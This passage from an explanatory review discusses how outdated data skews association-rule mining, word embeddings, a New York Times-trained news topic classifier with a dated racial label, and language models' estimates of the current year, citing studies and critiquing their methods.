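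To deal with this, Lee and colleagues divide the database into periods and process them in order. A pair becomes a candidate in the first period when it is frequent enough, and remains one only while its count since then meets the minimum for those periods. In the bookshop, B and C qualify in January and remain candidates. B and D also qualify in January, but drop out because they don't sell together in February. A second scan then counts the remaining candidates exactly. On artificial data, this method was orders of magnitude faster than an extended Apriori that tries each item with every possible period. The experiments measured only speed, so they don't show whether the added rules would have predicted later sales.

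### Updating and sliding windows

Incremental mining saves work when new transactions arrive. Kim and Ale's version processes only the new transactions and combines the results with stored counts from the old ones. This is meant to produce the same rules as a complete recount. If the shop only adds transactions and never removes old ones, incremental mining therefore also keeps old patterns and misses new ones.

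Their version can also delete transactions older than a chosen date. It then drops the intervals that end before that date, rechecks those that cross it, and looks for patterns that reach the minimum only when the remaining old data and the new data are combined. This requires the shop to store how often each frequent set occurred in every unit of time. If the shop moves the date forward with each update, it creates a sliding window. The table compares the methods for the worked examples, with minimums of 70% confidence and 1% support.

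| Method | Confidence of A → B | Support of N and P |
|---|---|---|
| All transactions | 74%, kept | 0.5%, missed |
| Incremental, nothing deleted | 74%, kept | 0.5%, missed |
| Minimum support lowered to 0.4% | 74%, kept | 0.5%, found |
| Counting within lifetimes | 74%, kept | 5%, found |
| Latest 400,000 transactions | 65%, dropped | 1.25%, found |
| Latest 100,000 transactions | 20%, dropped | 5%, found |

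Only the windows correct both errors. They can be longer than a window for estimating a share, because they only have to move each figure to the right side of its minimum. A window four times as long as the recent period does this, but only narrowly for A → B, whose confidence is 65% when the true figure is 20%. With a minimum of 60%, the outdated rule would stay.

A very short window lets in accidental patterns. If a shop has 1,000 products, each in 1% of transactions, and customers choose every product independently, each of the 499,500 possible pairs should occur about once in 10,000 transactions. By chance, some 1,800 pairs will occur at least five times, which gives them a lift of about five or more. An analyst who ranked pairs by lift would put these near the top, though a high confidence minimum would remove them because their confidence would be only about 5%. In a million transactions,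 each pair should occur about 100 times, and practically none will occur the 500 times needed for a lift of five.

Calendar-based mining looks for rules that hold in particular months or at particular times of day. It keeps the old data that a window would discard, so it can find patterns that come back, such as products that sell together only in summer. Zimbrão and colleagues describe a supermarket where beer and chips appear together in 3% of all transactions, but perhaps in 50% of those between six and nine in the evening. They also found that a calendar rule about every morning must hold in each week of the data, so a web page created in the second week of a nine-week record can't be part of one. They proposed checking only the weeks in which the page existed, but had not yet built or tested the program. Calendar rules would not help with A → B, where the change is permanent.

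### Exchange rates from 1986 to 1996

An analyst can also calculate each rule's confidence for each year and see how it changes. Chen did this with the daily exchange rates of 12 currencies against the US dollar. Chen treated each day as a transaction, with items recording which currencies had risen or fallen since the day before. A rule might be that when the Australian and Canadian dollars fall, the Japanese yen rises.

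Many of these rules changed in opposite directions. From 1987 to 1991, "the Dutch guilder rises and the German mark falls" became a better predictor of a rise in the Spanish peseta, while "the New Zealand dollar rises and the yen falls" became a worse one. Chen calls these competing rules and found 807 cases among those predicting the peseta, 755 for the French franc, 548 for the mark, 317 for the Swedish krona and 311 for the New Zealand dollar.

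In other cases, a combined rule improved as its parts got worse. Between 1990 and 1992, a fall in the Canadian dollar became a less reliable sign that the peseta would rise, and so did a joint fall in the Australian dollar, the franc and the pound. But a fall in all four became a more reliable sign. Chen groups these cases with the opposite kind, where the combined rule gets worse as its parts improve. Together there are 107 cases for the peseta and 752 across the five currencies. Pooling the confidences would have hidden all these changes.

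It is less clear how many of the changes were real. Some trends cover only three years, and two unrelated series of three random values have a correlation below −0.9 about one time in seven. With so many combinations of currencies, many opposite trends should arise by chance. The guilder was also closely tied to the mark, so there were probably few days when one rose and the other fell, and the confidence of a rule based on those days would fluctuate even if the market didn't change. Chen's experiments did not test whether the latest year's rules predicted the next year better than pooled rules did.

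### Hospital records

Hospitals have used changes in association rules as warning signs. Moser, Jones and Brossette (1999), in *Application of data mining to intensive care unit microbiologic data*, describe a system that tracks the confidence of rules about infections over time, so that a shift can alert staff to a new infection or to growing drug resistance. In tests with data from an Alabama hospital, it found potentially interesting patterns that had been unknown, but Moser and colleagues left its clinical usefulness to later studies. *Improving Prediction Accuracy of "Central Line-Associated Blood Stream Infections"* describes an extension that looks for rules with low support and low confidence, because an outbreak may begin with a handful of cases. This search also finds many unimportant rules, which the extension filters out with templates.

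Old patterns are a more direct concern when software recommends treatment. OrderRex adapts online shops' "customers who bought this also bought" recommendations to the tests and drugs that doctors order. Atlas of Science's *OrderRex doctors who ordered this also ordered*, a summary for general readers, leaves open whether past practice represents "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob". If good practice changes, such a system still counts the orders doctors placed before the change, just as old purchases still count towards the rule A → B.

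A recent study of antibiotic resistance has features of the missing-pair error. *Exploring the evolution of multidrug resistance patterns in ESKAPEE pathogens* (Rajendran, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) applied Apriori to 605,118 bacterial samples collected in 83 countries from 2004 to 2022. Each sample was a transaction, and its items were the drugs that the bacteria resisted or were susceptible to. The researchers had planned to require 30% support but lowered the minimum to 10% because resistance to many drugs was too rare. With at least 80% confidence and a lift of at least 2, they still found 21,412 rules for seven groups of bacteria.

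Even a 10% minimum for support can exclude a new pattern. Rajendran and colleagues coded a missing test result as 0, so samples never tested against a drug still counted in the denominator. Suppose laboratories began testing a drug only in the last four of the 19 years, and 40% of samples from those years were resistant to both that drug and another. With equal numbers of samples each year, the pair's support across all 19 years would be 8.4%, and Apriori would discard it.

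The researchers' online dashboard can avoid this, because it also shows rules by year, country and patients' age. But dividing the data this way quickly leaves few samples in each group. *Enterococcus faecium*, a common cause of hospital infections, accounts for 3% of the samples, which is about 950 a year, or an average of a dozen per country. When a selection yields nothing, the dashboard displays "No rules extracted", whether there were too few samples or the patterns fell below the minimums. A doctor therefore can't tell whether a new combination of resistances is absent or just too rare in the data to be listed.

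## Word vectors and a news classifier trained on articles from 1987 to 2007

Many language programs start by counting which words appear near each other. From these counts, a program can learn a word vector (also called a word embedding), which is a list of numbers representing a word. Words used in similar ways have similar vectors. If the counts combine old and new text, a word's vector can keep associations that the word has since lost. One news classifier combines word vectors with topic labels that New York Times staff gave to articles between 1987 and 2007, and researchers have examined how it handles articles from the 2020s.

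### Learning from neighbouring words

The method relies on an idea of the linguist Zellig Harris, that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. Someone who doesn't know the word "brook" can learn a lot from sentences in which it stands near "water" and "trout". A program goes through the text and pairs each word, w, with each of its neighbours, c, for instance the two words on either side. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how strongly a word and a neighbour go together:

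PMI(w, c) = log[P(w,c) / (P(w)P(c))]

P(w,c) is the share of all pairs that consist of w and c. P(w) is the share with w as the word, and P(c) is the share with c as the neighbour. The fraction is the lift of an association rule, computed over word pairs instead of shopping baskets. A PMI of 0 means the two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and a positive PMI means they occur together more often.

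The popular program word2vec, from 2013, learns word vectors without calculating this table. It gives every word one vector for its role as a word and another for its role as a neighbour. For each real pair in the text, it makes up k false pairs by drawing neighbours at random, and it adjusts the vectors until they separate real pairs from false ones as well as possible. To score a pair, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The total, x, gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)) that the pair is real.

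Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this training leads. Suppose a pair occurs a times in the text and b times among the false pairs. The best probability for it is then the share of real ones, a/(a + b), which requires e^x = a/b. Writing #(w,c) for the number of times the pair occurs in the text, #(w) and #(c) for the counts of the word and the neighbour, and |D| for the number of all real pairs, a is #(w,c) and b is on average k × #(w) × #(c)/|D|. Therefore

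x = log[#(w,c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c))] − log k = PMI(w,c) − log k

So word2vec approximately factorises a shifted PMI table. It learns two sets of vectors whose products approximate the PMI table with every entry lowered by log k. The match isn't exact because a few hundred numbers per word can't reproduce a table with a column for every neighbour. In Levy and Goldberg's tests on Wikipedia, with one false pair for each real one, the training objective was 31% off its best possible value with vectors of 100 numbers and 7% off with vectors of 1,000.

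When word2vec can't fit every word pair, it allows larger errors on rare pairs than on frequent ones. It therefore tends to represent an association found in many years of text more accurately than one that has just appeared. Very rare words may get no vector at all. Levy and Goldberg left out every word that occurred fewer than 100 times in a corpus of 1.5 billion words. A recently coined word can fall below such a cutoff, just as a new product can fall below a minimum support threshold.

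### Pooling two eras

PMI doesn't use dates, and neither do support and confidence. Suppose a newspaper archive yields nine million word pairs from an old period and one million from a recent one. In both periods, "stream" is the main word in 1,000 of every million pairs, and "river" and "video" are each the neighbour in 2,000. By chance alone, "stream" would appear with each of these neighbours twice per million pairs. In the old text, "stream" actually appears with "river" 100 times per million pairs and with "video" twice. In the recent text, it appears with "river" 20 times per million and with "video" 100 times.

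| Text | "stream" with "river" | "stream" with "video" | PMI with "river" | PMI with "video" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 9 million pairs | 900 | 18 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Recent, 1 million pairs | 20 | 100 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Pooled, 10 million pairs | 920 | 118 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

In current usage, "stream" appears with "video" five times as often as with "river". In the pooled counts, it appears with "river" almost eight times as often as with "video", and the PMI for "river" has barely changed. A vector trained on the whole archive would still place "stream" among words for water. The two associations become equal only when recent text makes up 55% of the archive, which would take about 11 million recent pairs.

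How often the word appears in each period also matters, as it does with products whose sales rise or fall. If "stream" had become five times as common in the recent period, with the same mix of neighbours, "river" would lead in the pooled counts by only about two to one, instead of about eight to one.

Word2vec also gives "stream" one vector for all periods. The word has the same vector in an article about films as in one about fishing, and that vector is a compromise between the two uses. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) calls such methods static and contrasts them with BERT, a later language model that forms a new vector each time a word occurs, based on the words around it. In BERT, "film" and "subscription" in the same sentence can move "stream" towards its newer sense. This helps only if the training text contained enough examples of the newer sense for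 the model to learn it.

### Vectors from separate decades

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) used nine sets of word2vec vectors, a separate set for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on American books and other historical texts. They measured whether each occupation's vector was closer to words such as "she" and "female" or to words such as "he" and "male". They then compared this score with the percentage of women in that occupation in the US census.

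In every decade, occupations with more women were closer to the female words, but the fit was loose. In the weakest decade, the census figures explained only about 12% of the variation in the scores (r² = 0.123). The relation hardly changed over time, though. A single formula for all decades fitted almost as well as one with an extra term for each decade (r² of 0.236 against 0.298), so a given score stood for roughly the same share of women whether the text was from 1920 or 1980. From the 1950s to the 1990s, as women entered more occupations, the average score moved towards neutral.

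The vectors also reflected changes in attitude. Surveys of Princeton students in 1933 and 1969 asked which traits they considered typical of Chinese people, and the change in their answers explained 47% of the variation in how the vectors changed. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but was not in the top 100 in 1990. Garg and colleagues caution against relying on single words because the vectors are noisy.

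The New York Times shows similar changes over a shorter time. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* describes separate vectors for each year of the newspaper. In 1986, the ten words closest to terms for LGBTQ people included "promiscuity", "bestiality" and "pornography", and in 2015 they included "equality" and "couples". "Abortion" was on the list in both years. Not every hostile association weakened. Garg and colleagues found that words for terrorism were closer to words for Islam than to words for Christianity throughout their New York Times data, which ran from 1988 to 2005. The association with Islam grew after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and again after September 11, 2001. Pooling these years would make the newspaper's later language look more hostile to gay people than it was, and less hostile to Muslims.

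These results show that vectors reflect the period of their text, but pooled vectors are not always badly out of date. The Google News vectors, a widely used set trained on about 100 billion words of news, pool articles from different times. Garg and colleagues compared them with the occupations of 2015. The vectors explained half of the variation between occupations (r² = 0.499), and occupations with equal numbers of men and women had scores close to neutral. One reason may be that the ranking of occupations by their share of women changes slowly. If nurses are mostly women and mechanics mostly men in both the old and the new text, pooling the texts does little harm to a comparison between the two occupations.

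The vectors reflect more than employment figures. Garg and colleagues compared them with an online survey that rated how strongly people associate each occupation with men or women. Among occupations with both survey and employment data, the ratings explained 66% of the variation in the Google News scores, and the actual percentage of women explained 45%. Where the ratings differed from the employment figures, the vectors tended to differ in the same direction. Part of what looks like an outdated association may therefore be a stereotype that people still hold, which newer text would also contain.

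### Tracing an association to particular articles

Some articles affect an association far more than others, though the pooled arithmetic treats all text from a period alike. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) developed a way to estimate how removing one article would change an association, without retraining the vectors each time. They applied it to New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, studying the tendency of science words to lie closer to male words and arts words to female ones. They measured this tendency as a difference in standard deviations, which was 1.35 in word2vec vectors.

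The figure fell to 0.11 when Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to it, less than 1% of the collection. The vectors performed as well as before on general word puzzles. With GloVe, another program that learns vectors from neighbouring words, removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the association. Removing articles at random made no significant difference in the New York Times collection.

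Most of the influential articles made sense as causes. Those that strengthened the association were mainly about male scientists and engineers. They included a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all men, and several obituaries, including one of an astronomer who died at 93. Selecting recent articles by publication date would keep these obituaries, even though most of the careers they describe took place decades earlier. One of the articles that most weakened the association was a report on unequal pay and recognition for women in astronomy.

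Astronomy comes up so often because it was the rarest of the science words in the test, and the vectors of rare words depend on few articles. Brunet and colleagues found that the logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 83% of the variation in how far it moved when they removed articles. This makes their measure easy to manipulate, so the large effect of removing 0.07% of the articles shouldn't be taken as typical of the vectors as a whole. The finding also suggests that a few new articles can update a rare word's vector, while a common word's vector needs many.

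Deleting the obvious words from the training text would not be enough to remove an association, because some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms. These articles affected the tested words indirectly, through neighbours that the synonyms and the tested words shared.

### The label "blacks"

The New York Times Annotated Corpus, the collection that Brunet and colleagues used, is also a common source of labels for training news classifiers. It contains 1,855,658 documents published between 1 January 1987 and 19 June 2007, according to Ananny in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*. Library scientists tagged over 1.5 million of the articles by hand, choosing topics, people and places from a fixed vocabulary, according to Washington University Libraries, which hold a copy. Researchers have used the corpus for tasks from detecting news events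 to writing summaries. The topic classifiers in MIT News Classify, a package from 2020, were trained on the corpus's tags.

In *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI*, Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues (2025) examined a classifier they had used in their own research on news coverage. It assigns each article a probability for each of the 600 most frequent labels in the corpus. An article can receive several labels, and the research tool displayed those with a probability above 0.2.

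The classifier learns from labelled New York Times articles and represents their words with vectors trained on Google News. The vectors let it handle words that were rare in the labelled articles. If it has learned that "lawsuit" points to a legal topic, it can treat "litigation" similarly, because the two words have similar vectors. But it can't do this for a word that has no vector, or whose vector reflects another meaning.

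One of the labels the tool displayed was "blacks". As a noun for Black Americans, the word now sounds dated, and it sets the people it describes apart. It was the 52nd most common label in the corpus, on 22,332 articles, or 1.2% of the total. A separate label, "blacks (in US)", was on 9,317 articles, and the two often appeared together. Both the label "blacks" and the noun became less frequent in the newspaper between 1987 and 2007, and the noun's presence in an article was a good predictor of the label (a correlation of 0.82). The label "discrimination" was also on 17% of the articles labeled "blacks".

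A classifier trained on this corpus will reproduce the category's old name, but the displayed name is easy to change. Bhargava and colleagues wanted to know what the category contained and whether it still fitted current news.

### Scores on old and recent articles

They ran the classifier on four groups of articles.

| Articles | Number | Expected scores for "blacks" |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, with the label | 5,000 | High |
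| New York Times, without the label | 5,000 | Low |
| Black US media, April 2023 | 437 | High |
| US national media, April 2023 | 8,163 | Spread similar to the training data |

Among the articles that scored above 0.2, those from Black US media (outlets that mainly serve Black communities) had lower scores than those from any other group, including the few unlabelled New York Times articles that had passed the threshold by mistake. Bhargava and colleagues had expected Black US media to have the largest share of high scores after the labelled New York Times articles.

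Bhargava and colleagues read the 25 highest-scoring articles in each group. Police, juries, lawsuits, racism and discrimination were prominent in the labelled New York Times articles and in the national media. The Black outlets' articles covered more varied topics, with fewer stories about policing and more about individuals. The researchers connect this with earlier findings that mainstream coverage of Black Americans concentrated on crime, victimhood and poverty. A classifier that learned the category from such coverage would be less certain about a story that involves none of them.

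Who wrote the articles, and for whom, explains the low scores better than the age of the training data does. The national articles are from the same month as those in the Black US media, so both groups are equally far from 1987–2007. An outlet whose readers are mostly Black has less reason to mention that the people in a story are Black, and a classifier that depends on such mentions would give its articles low scores in any year. Articles from Black newspapers of the 1990s, labelled by the same rules, might have corrected the error better than New York Times articles from 2023. In Suresh and Guttag's terms, this is representation bias, but it doesn't come from a change over time.

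The selection method also partly explains why the top national articles resemble the old New York Times ones. The researchers read the articles that the classifier scored highest, and it gives high scores to articles that resemble its training data. Their sample can show what kinds of text trigger the label, but not how national media covered Black Americans in 2023.

### Finding the influential words

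Bhargava and colleagues used LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions, to find out which words produced the label. LIME makes many copies of an article, removes some words from each, and runs the classifier on them. It then fits a simple formula in which each word raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, called its weight. If copies without a word tend to score much lower, that word gets a large positive weight. The researchers chose 20 articles at random from those scoring above 0.2 in each group, made 1,000 altered copies of each, and averaged the weights of the most influential words.

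The words that raised the score included "racial", "racism", "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women". Words for Asian Americans, Jewish people and LGBTQ people did not appear. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that these groups may have been missing from the samples by chance, that journalists may have written about them differently, or that their rights may have received less attention from 1987 to 2007.

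LIME's formula treats words as acting independently, which is often wrong for text. If an article contains both "racial" and "racism", and either one is enough to trigger the label, removing just one changes nothing, and only copies without both score lower. LIME would divide the effect between the two words, making each look moderately important, when the classifier needs only one of them. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and compared the LIME results with their own reading of the articles.

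Another limitation is that all 80 articles had scored above 0.2. The averages therefore show what makes the classifier apply the label, but not why it missed other articles, including those in Black US media that scored below the threshold.

### Anti-Asian racism and Black Lives Matter

The researchers then hand-picked eight recent articles on subjects where they suspected errors. Two were about discrimination against Asian Americans during the Covid-19 pandemic. The one from CNN scored 0.04 for the label "blacks", and the classifier labelled it as health coverage. The one from Fox News scored 0.35, mainly because it contained the word "racism", and the tool would have displayed the label "blacks" at that score.

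Bhargava and colleagues conclude that the label works partly as a "racism detector", but an unreliable one, since it misses articles that describe racism without using the word. The CNN article's low score of 0.04 is an error only if someone uses the label to find stories about racism, because the article was not about Black Americans.

The effect of the Fox score also depends on the tool's threshold. The label had a probability of 0.35, so the tool would not have displayed it with a threshold of 0.5. But a higher threshold would also remove the label from more articles in Black US media, whose scores were already low. Bhargava and colleagues warn that the choice of threshold can strongly affect results on new articles.

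The classifier also could not give any article a label for Asian Americans. The corpus had such labels, but none was frequent enough to be among the 600 that the classifier learned. Fixing this might not require newer data, because a classifier that learned more labels from the same old articles could have named the right group.

Four other articles were about Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence and racism that began in 2013. Three scored between 0.65 and 0.77, with "Black" as the most influential word. The fourth, a Fox News article about the movement's fundraising, scored 0.02. It mostly used the acronym "BLM" instead of the full name.

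So the classifier could handle a movement that began six years after its newest labelled article, as long as the name contained a familiar word. It may not have recognised the movement, and would probably have responded in the same way to any article that often used "Black" in a similar context.

Savage (2025), in *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools*, a summary for the news research project Media Cloud, attributes the miss to "BLM" emerging after the training period. The movement's acronym did, but "BLM" has long also stood for the Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency that administers much of the public land in the western United States. If the Google News vectors include "BLM", its vector may well lie near words for grazing and mining. The classifier would then have had an old meaning for the term, as with "stream" and "river", rather than no meaning.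 Either way, the score would be close to zero.

### Old attitudes or missing words

These examples are too few to show how often the classifier fails. Even if the four Black Lives Matter articles were a random sample, one miss in four would be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between 1% and 81%. But the researchers were looking for likely errors, which is a sensible way to find out how a system can fail but makes failures look more common than they are. The researchers also note that none of them identifies as Black American, and that they sought comments from Black researchers and editors to compensate in part.

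It is also hard to tell from a score whether an old attitude or a missing word caused it. Bhargava and colleagues describe the label as evidence of outdated racial attitudes in the classifier. The link between "racism" and "blacks" fits this description, but it could also simply be an accurate summary of the newspaper's coverage, if most New York Times articles that mentioned racism between 1987 and 2007 were about Black Americans. The link would then become historical-data bias if later coverage mentioned racism against other groups more often. The pandemic articles suggest that it did, but two articles can't establish this.

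Replacing "BLM" with "Black Lives Matter" throughout the fundraising article and running the classifier again could test whether vocabulary caused the low score. A rise from 0.02 to the level of the other three articles would mean that vocabulary was the problem. If the score stayed low, the cause would more likely be the subject, since fundraising is far from the crime and court stories that tend to get the label. For the link with "racism", a fairer test would be to train the same classifier on recent New York Times articles, labelled by the same rules, and compare the two classifiers on the same current articles, so that only the period of the training data differed.

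That test would be expensive because people would have to read and label new articles. New vectors require only text, which is plentiful, so a developer can replace the Google News vectors with more recent ones and retrain the classifier on the old labelled articles. This would probably fix "BLM", because its new vector would be closer to words in those articles. But the categories and the link between "racism" and "blacks" would still come from articles published by June 2007.

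Newer text can also carry racial associations. *The news in black and white* (2025) reports on word2vec vectors trained on Covid-19 vaccination coverage from 76 South African news sources. The vectors showed consistent racial bias on socioeconomic subjects, while the results on health were weaker and mixed. Bhargava and colleagues recommend that newsrooms find out what a system learned from and test it on current articles before using it, especially on subjects that matter to their own audience. They don't recommend giving up such tools.

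## What year language models take it to be

The news classifier learned its labels from articles published no later than 2007. A language model's training text can be much more recent, but old versions of a fact may still appear in it more often than the new one. Researchers have therefore tried to determine which year a model's answers fit best. For one model, two ways of asking gave results twelve years apart.

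### How pretraining text is spread over time

The training data of OLMo 2, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, is public and ends in December 2023. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted how often each year appeared in this data in the phrase "In [year]". The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining, which used a large general collection of web text, and 2010 in the second stage, which used a smaller and more carefully chosen collection.

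The counts cover the years that texts mention, regardless of when people wrote the texts. An article from 2020 about the financial crisis adds to the count for 2008. By the end of 2023, writers had had 15 years to look back on 2008 but only one to look back on 2022. The peak could therefore fall well before the cutoff even if people had written the same amount every year.

Publication dates are uneven too. Much of the web text used for training comes from Common Crawl, which has saved large samples of the web, known as dumps, since 2007. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024), a report on a European language model, lists 60 dumps from 2014 to 2023. Of these, 23 are from 2018–2019 and only 11 are from 2022–2023.

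A new dump also contains a lot of old text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 30–40% of the web addresses in the 2024 and 2025 dumps it used were new. The rest had been in earlier dumps, though some of those pages had changed since. The developers of FineWeb, a collection drawn from 96 dumps, tried removing duplicates across all of them, but the remaining text was worse, with more advertising and lists of keywords. They therefore removed duplicates only within each dump, so a page that stays online for years can enter the collection many times.

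The kind of text also changes over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) represents documents as lists of numbers and tracks how their average moves from year to year. Within a single collection, the average moved about as far as two separate collections, DCLM and Nemotron-CC, were from each other in 2013. The estimated share of AI-written text also rose sharply in recent years. Both changes are evidence of covariate shift, but they don't show how many facts in the older text are out of date.

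### Effective cutoffs

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured how old a model's version of Wikipedia is. They took about 5,000 of the most edited articles, collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and calculated how well a model predicted the opening of each version. Their measure was perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(w_i))

N is the number of words or word pieces in the text, and p(w_i) is the probability the model gave to the i-th one, given those before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Text that resembles the training data has a low perplexity, so Cheng and colleagues called the month with the lowest perplexity the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

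The training data for the model RedPajama included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Researchers searched the data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most came from the web dumps, and software for deleting duplicates had missed them because the copies differed slightly, for example in their citation numbers.

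Three models trained on another collection, the Pile, had no such lag. Their effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. The Pile's developers included that copy three times, and web dumps made up a smaller part of their data. Cheng and colleagues also tested a model trained on the Pile with duplicates removed, including the extra copies of Wikipedia, and its effective cutoff was earlier. This comparison is close to an experiment on how the share of old text affects the cutoff, since the sources were the same and the main difference was the number of copies of the newest version in the training data.

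News articles gave a different result from Wikipedia. For models whose web text ended in 2020, perplexity on New York Times articles began to rise in early 2020, as the stated cutoff would suggest. A newspaper article usually has only one version, so no older versions outweigh the new one. The same model can therefore have different effective cutoffs for different sources.

### Answers that were right in earlier years

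Perplexity on old Wikipedia pages doesn't show which year's answer a model will give to a question. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) asked models about 20,000 questions based on Wikipedia tables. Each question had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They scored each model's answers against the correct ones for every year, from 0 to 100, by how many words matched. Llama 2, whose training data ended in September 2022, scored best against the answers for 2019.

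The largest version of Llama 2 scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022. When the researchers counted whichever year fitted best, it scored 55.9. The second score is inflated because each answer has up to 24 chances to match, but the wide gap suggests that many wrong answers were outdated rather than invented. The questions also made it unusually hard for a model to give the current answer. Those in the test set had 16.9 different answers on average, so a typical answer was correct for less than two years, and the newest had had little time to spread across the web.

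The model still contained some of the newer answers. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 5,000 other questions with their 2022 answers and no mention of the year. The score for 2022 rose 62%, to 27.9. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the model could not have learned their answers from the examples. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years did not produce the shift toward 2022, so practice with the question format was not the cause either. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five examples, raised the score almost as much, to 27.4.

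Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, introduced the term "nostalgia bias" for a language model's over-reliance on historical data when it generates text. They tested for it with questions from forecasting contests, such as what a president's approval rating would be on a given day. For each of 30 models, they compared accuracy on questions from the 20 months before its release with accuracy on questions from three earlier periods. The comparison used the statistic

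z = (a_old − a_recent) / √(a_old(1 − a_old)/n_old + a_recent(1 − a_recent)/n_recent)

where a is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. If a model answers 60% of 200 older questions correctly and 50% of 200 recent ones, z is 2.0. A difference this large in favour of the older questions would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

Nostalgia bias was the most common result. Eight models did significantly better on the older questions in all three comparisons, while five showed no significant difference in any. Three models showed the opposite bias, "neophilia bias", in one comparison each.

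The test doesn't isolate the effect of old text, though. Zhu and colleagues divided the questions by release date, but a model's training data ends some time before its release, so some of the recent questions are about events after the data ends. The older contests may also have been easier. And a model that is more accurate about 2018 than about 2022 doesn't necessarily have the bias as defined, which would mean giving 2018 answers to questions about 2022.

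### Verb tense and the direct question

Van Adrichem and colleagues used verb tense, rather than facts, to test which year a model treats as current. They gave the model phrases such as "In 2022 there" and recorded how likely it was to continue with "was" or "were", or with "is", "are" or "will". For a year well in the past, the past tense is more likely. They took the model's current year to be the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely than the past forms.

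They applied it to 13 base models, which have finished pretraining but not had post-training. The estimates missed the year of the training cutoff by about 10 months on average, compared with 2.7 years for the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues. The data for the larger of two versions of OLMo 2 ended in December 2023; the perplexity method gave September 2018 and the tense test gave 2024. Other wordings, including some with the verb before the year, gave consistent results. Adding a month to the sentence reduced the average error to nine months, but gave January 2029 for the larger OLMo 2.

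The researchers also asked the models for the year directly. Base models continue text and don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them prompts such as "Write a story about the current year. Story: The year is". The table gives the results for the smaller and larger OLMo 2 models, which have about one billion and seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

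| Stage | Most mentioned year | Direct answer | Verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pretraining stage | 2008 | 2015, 2016 | 2021, 2022 |
| Second pretraining stage | 2010 | 2011, 2016 | 2023, 2024 |
| After fine-tuning | 2023 | 2023, 2023 | Little changed |

Before fine-tuning, the direct answers were seven to twelve years behind the cutoff. They were also unstable. After the second stage, the smaller model's answers had a standard deviation of 15 years across wordings, and each year it named had a probability of only about 6%. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the first step of post-training, the answer was 2023 for every wording, with a probability of 60%.

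To find out why, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with altered examples. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model still answered consistently, but with 2021. When they added 200 to all the years, it answered 2223. So learning to follow instructions made the answer consistent, and the years in the fine-tuning examples largely determined which year the model gave. An ordinary chatbot's correct answer may therefore reveal little about its much larger body of pretraining text.

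### Why the tense test escapes the weight of old text

In the tense test, the year is part of the sentence. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 sentences that begin "In 2008 there", 98% of them in the past tense, and 1,000 that begin "In 2023 there", 40% of them in the past tense. A model that ignored the year would predict the past tense 93% of the time for both. A model that uses the year can predict it 40% of the time for 2023, however many sentences about 2008 there are. Similarly, in the profession example, a flexible model that knew the year could recover the current share of women.

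The training data supports this explanation. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted verb tenses in sentences of exactly this form and applied the same rule to the counts. This gave 2020 for the first stage of OLMo 2's data and 2024 for the second, close to the years the models gave. Older years were still mentioned most often, but the tense of sentences about recent years was enough to identify the current year.

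The tense test still lags somewhat. Its estimate was one or two years too early for eight of the 13 models and too late for only one. One possible reason is that text about a year keeps accumulating after the year ends. Suppose that by the end of 2023 a collection has 600 sentences about 2022 written in that year or earlier, 20% of them in the past tense, and 300 more written in 2023, all in the past tense. Then 420 of the 900 sentences, or 47%, are in the past tense, and the test would still count 2022 as the present. Another 300 past-tense sentences from the following year would raise the figure to 60%.

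The question "What year is it?" contains no date to separate old text from new, so every year in which people wrote "the year is" is a possible answer for the model. Most ordinary questions, including those about medical treatment, also lack such a date.

The two tests also rely on different processes inside the model. In the larger OLMo 2, van Adrichem and colleagues found that a single direction in the model's internal numbers linked the year to the tense. When they replaced the value along that direction with the value from a sentence about another year, the tense changed to match. They found no such consistent link for the direct question, where the parts of the model and prompt that mattered most varied with the wording.

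### Telling a model the date

The simplest remedy is to state the date in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 with a system prompt that gave the year as 2023, then changed the year in the prompt to each one from 1900 to 2250. The model's direct answer about the current year matched the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tense matched in 1.7%. Such a model could correctly answer that the year is 2026 and then write that "in 2025 there will be" an election that has already taken place.

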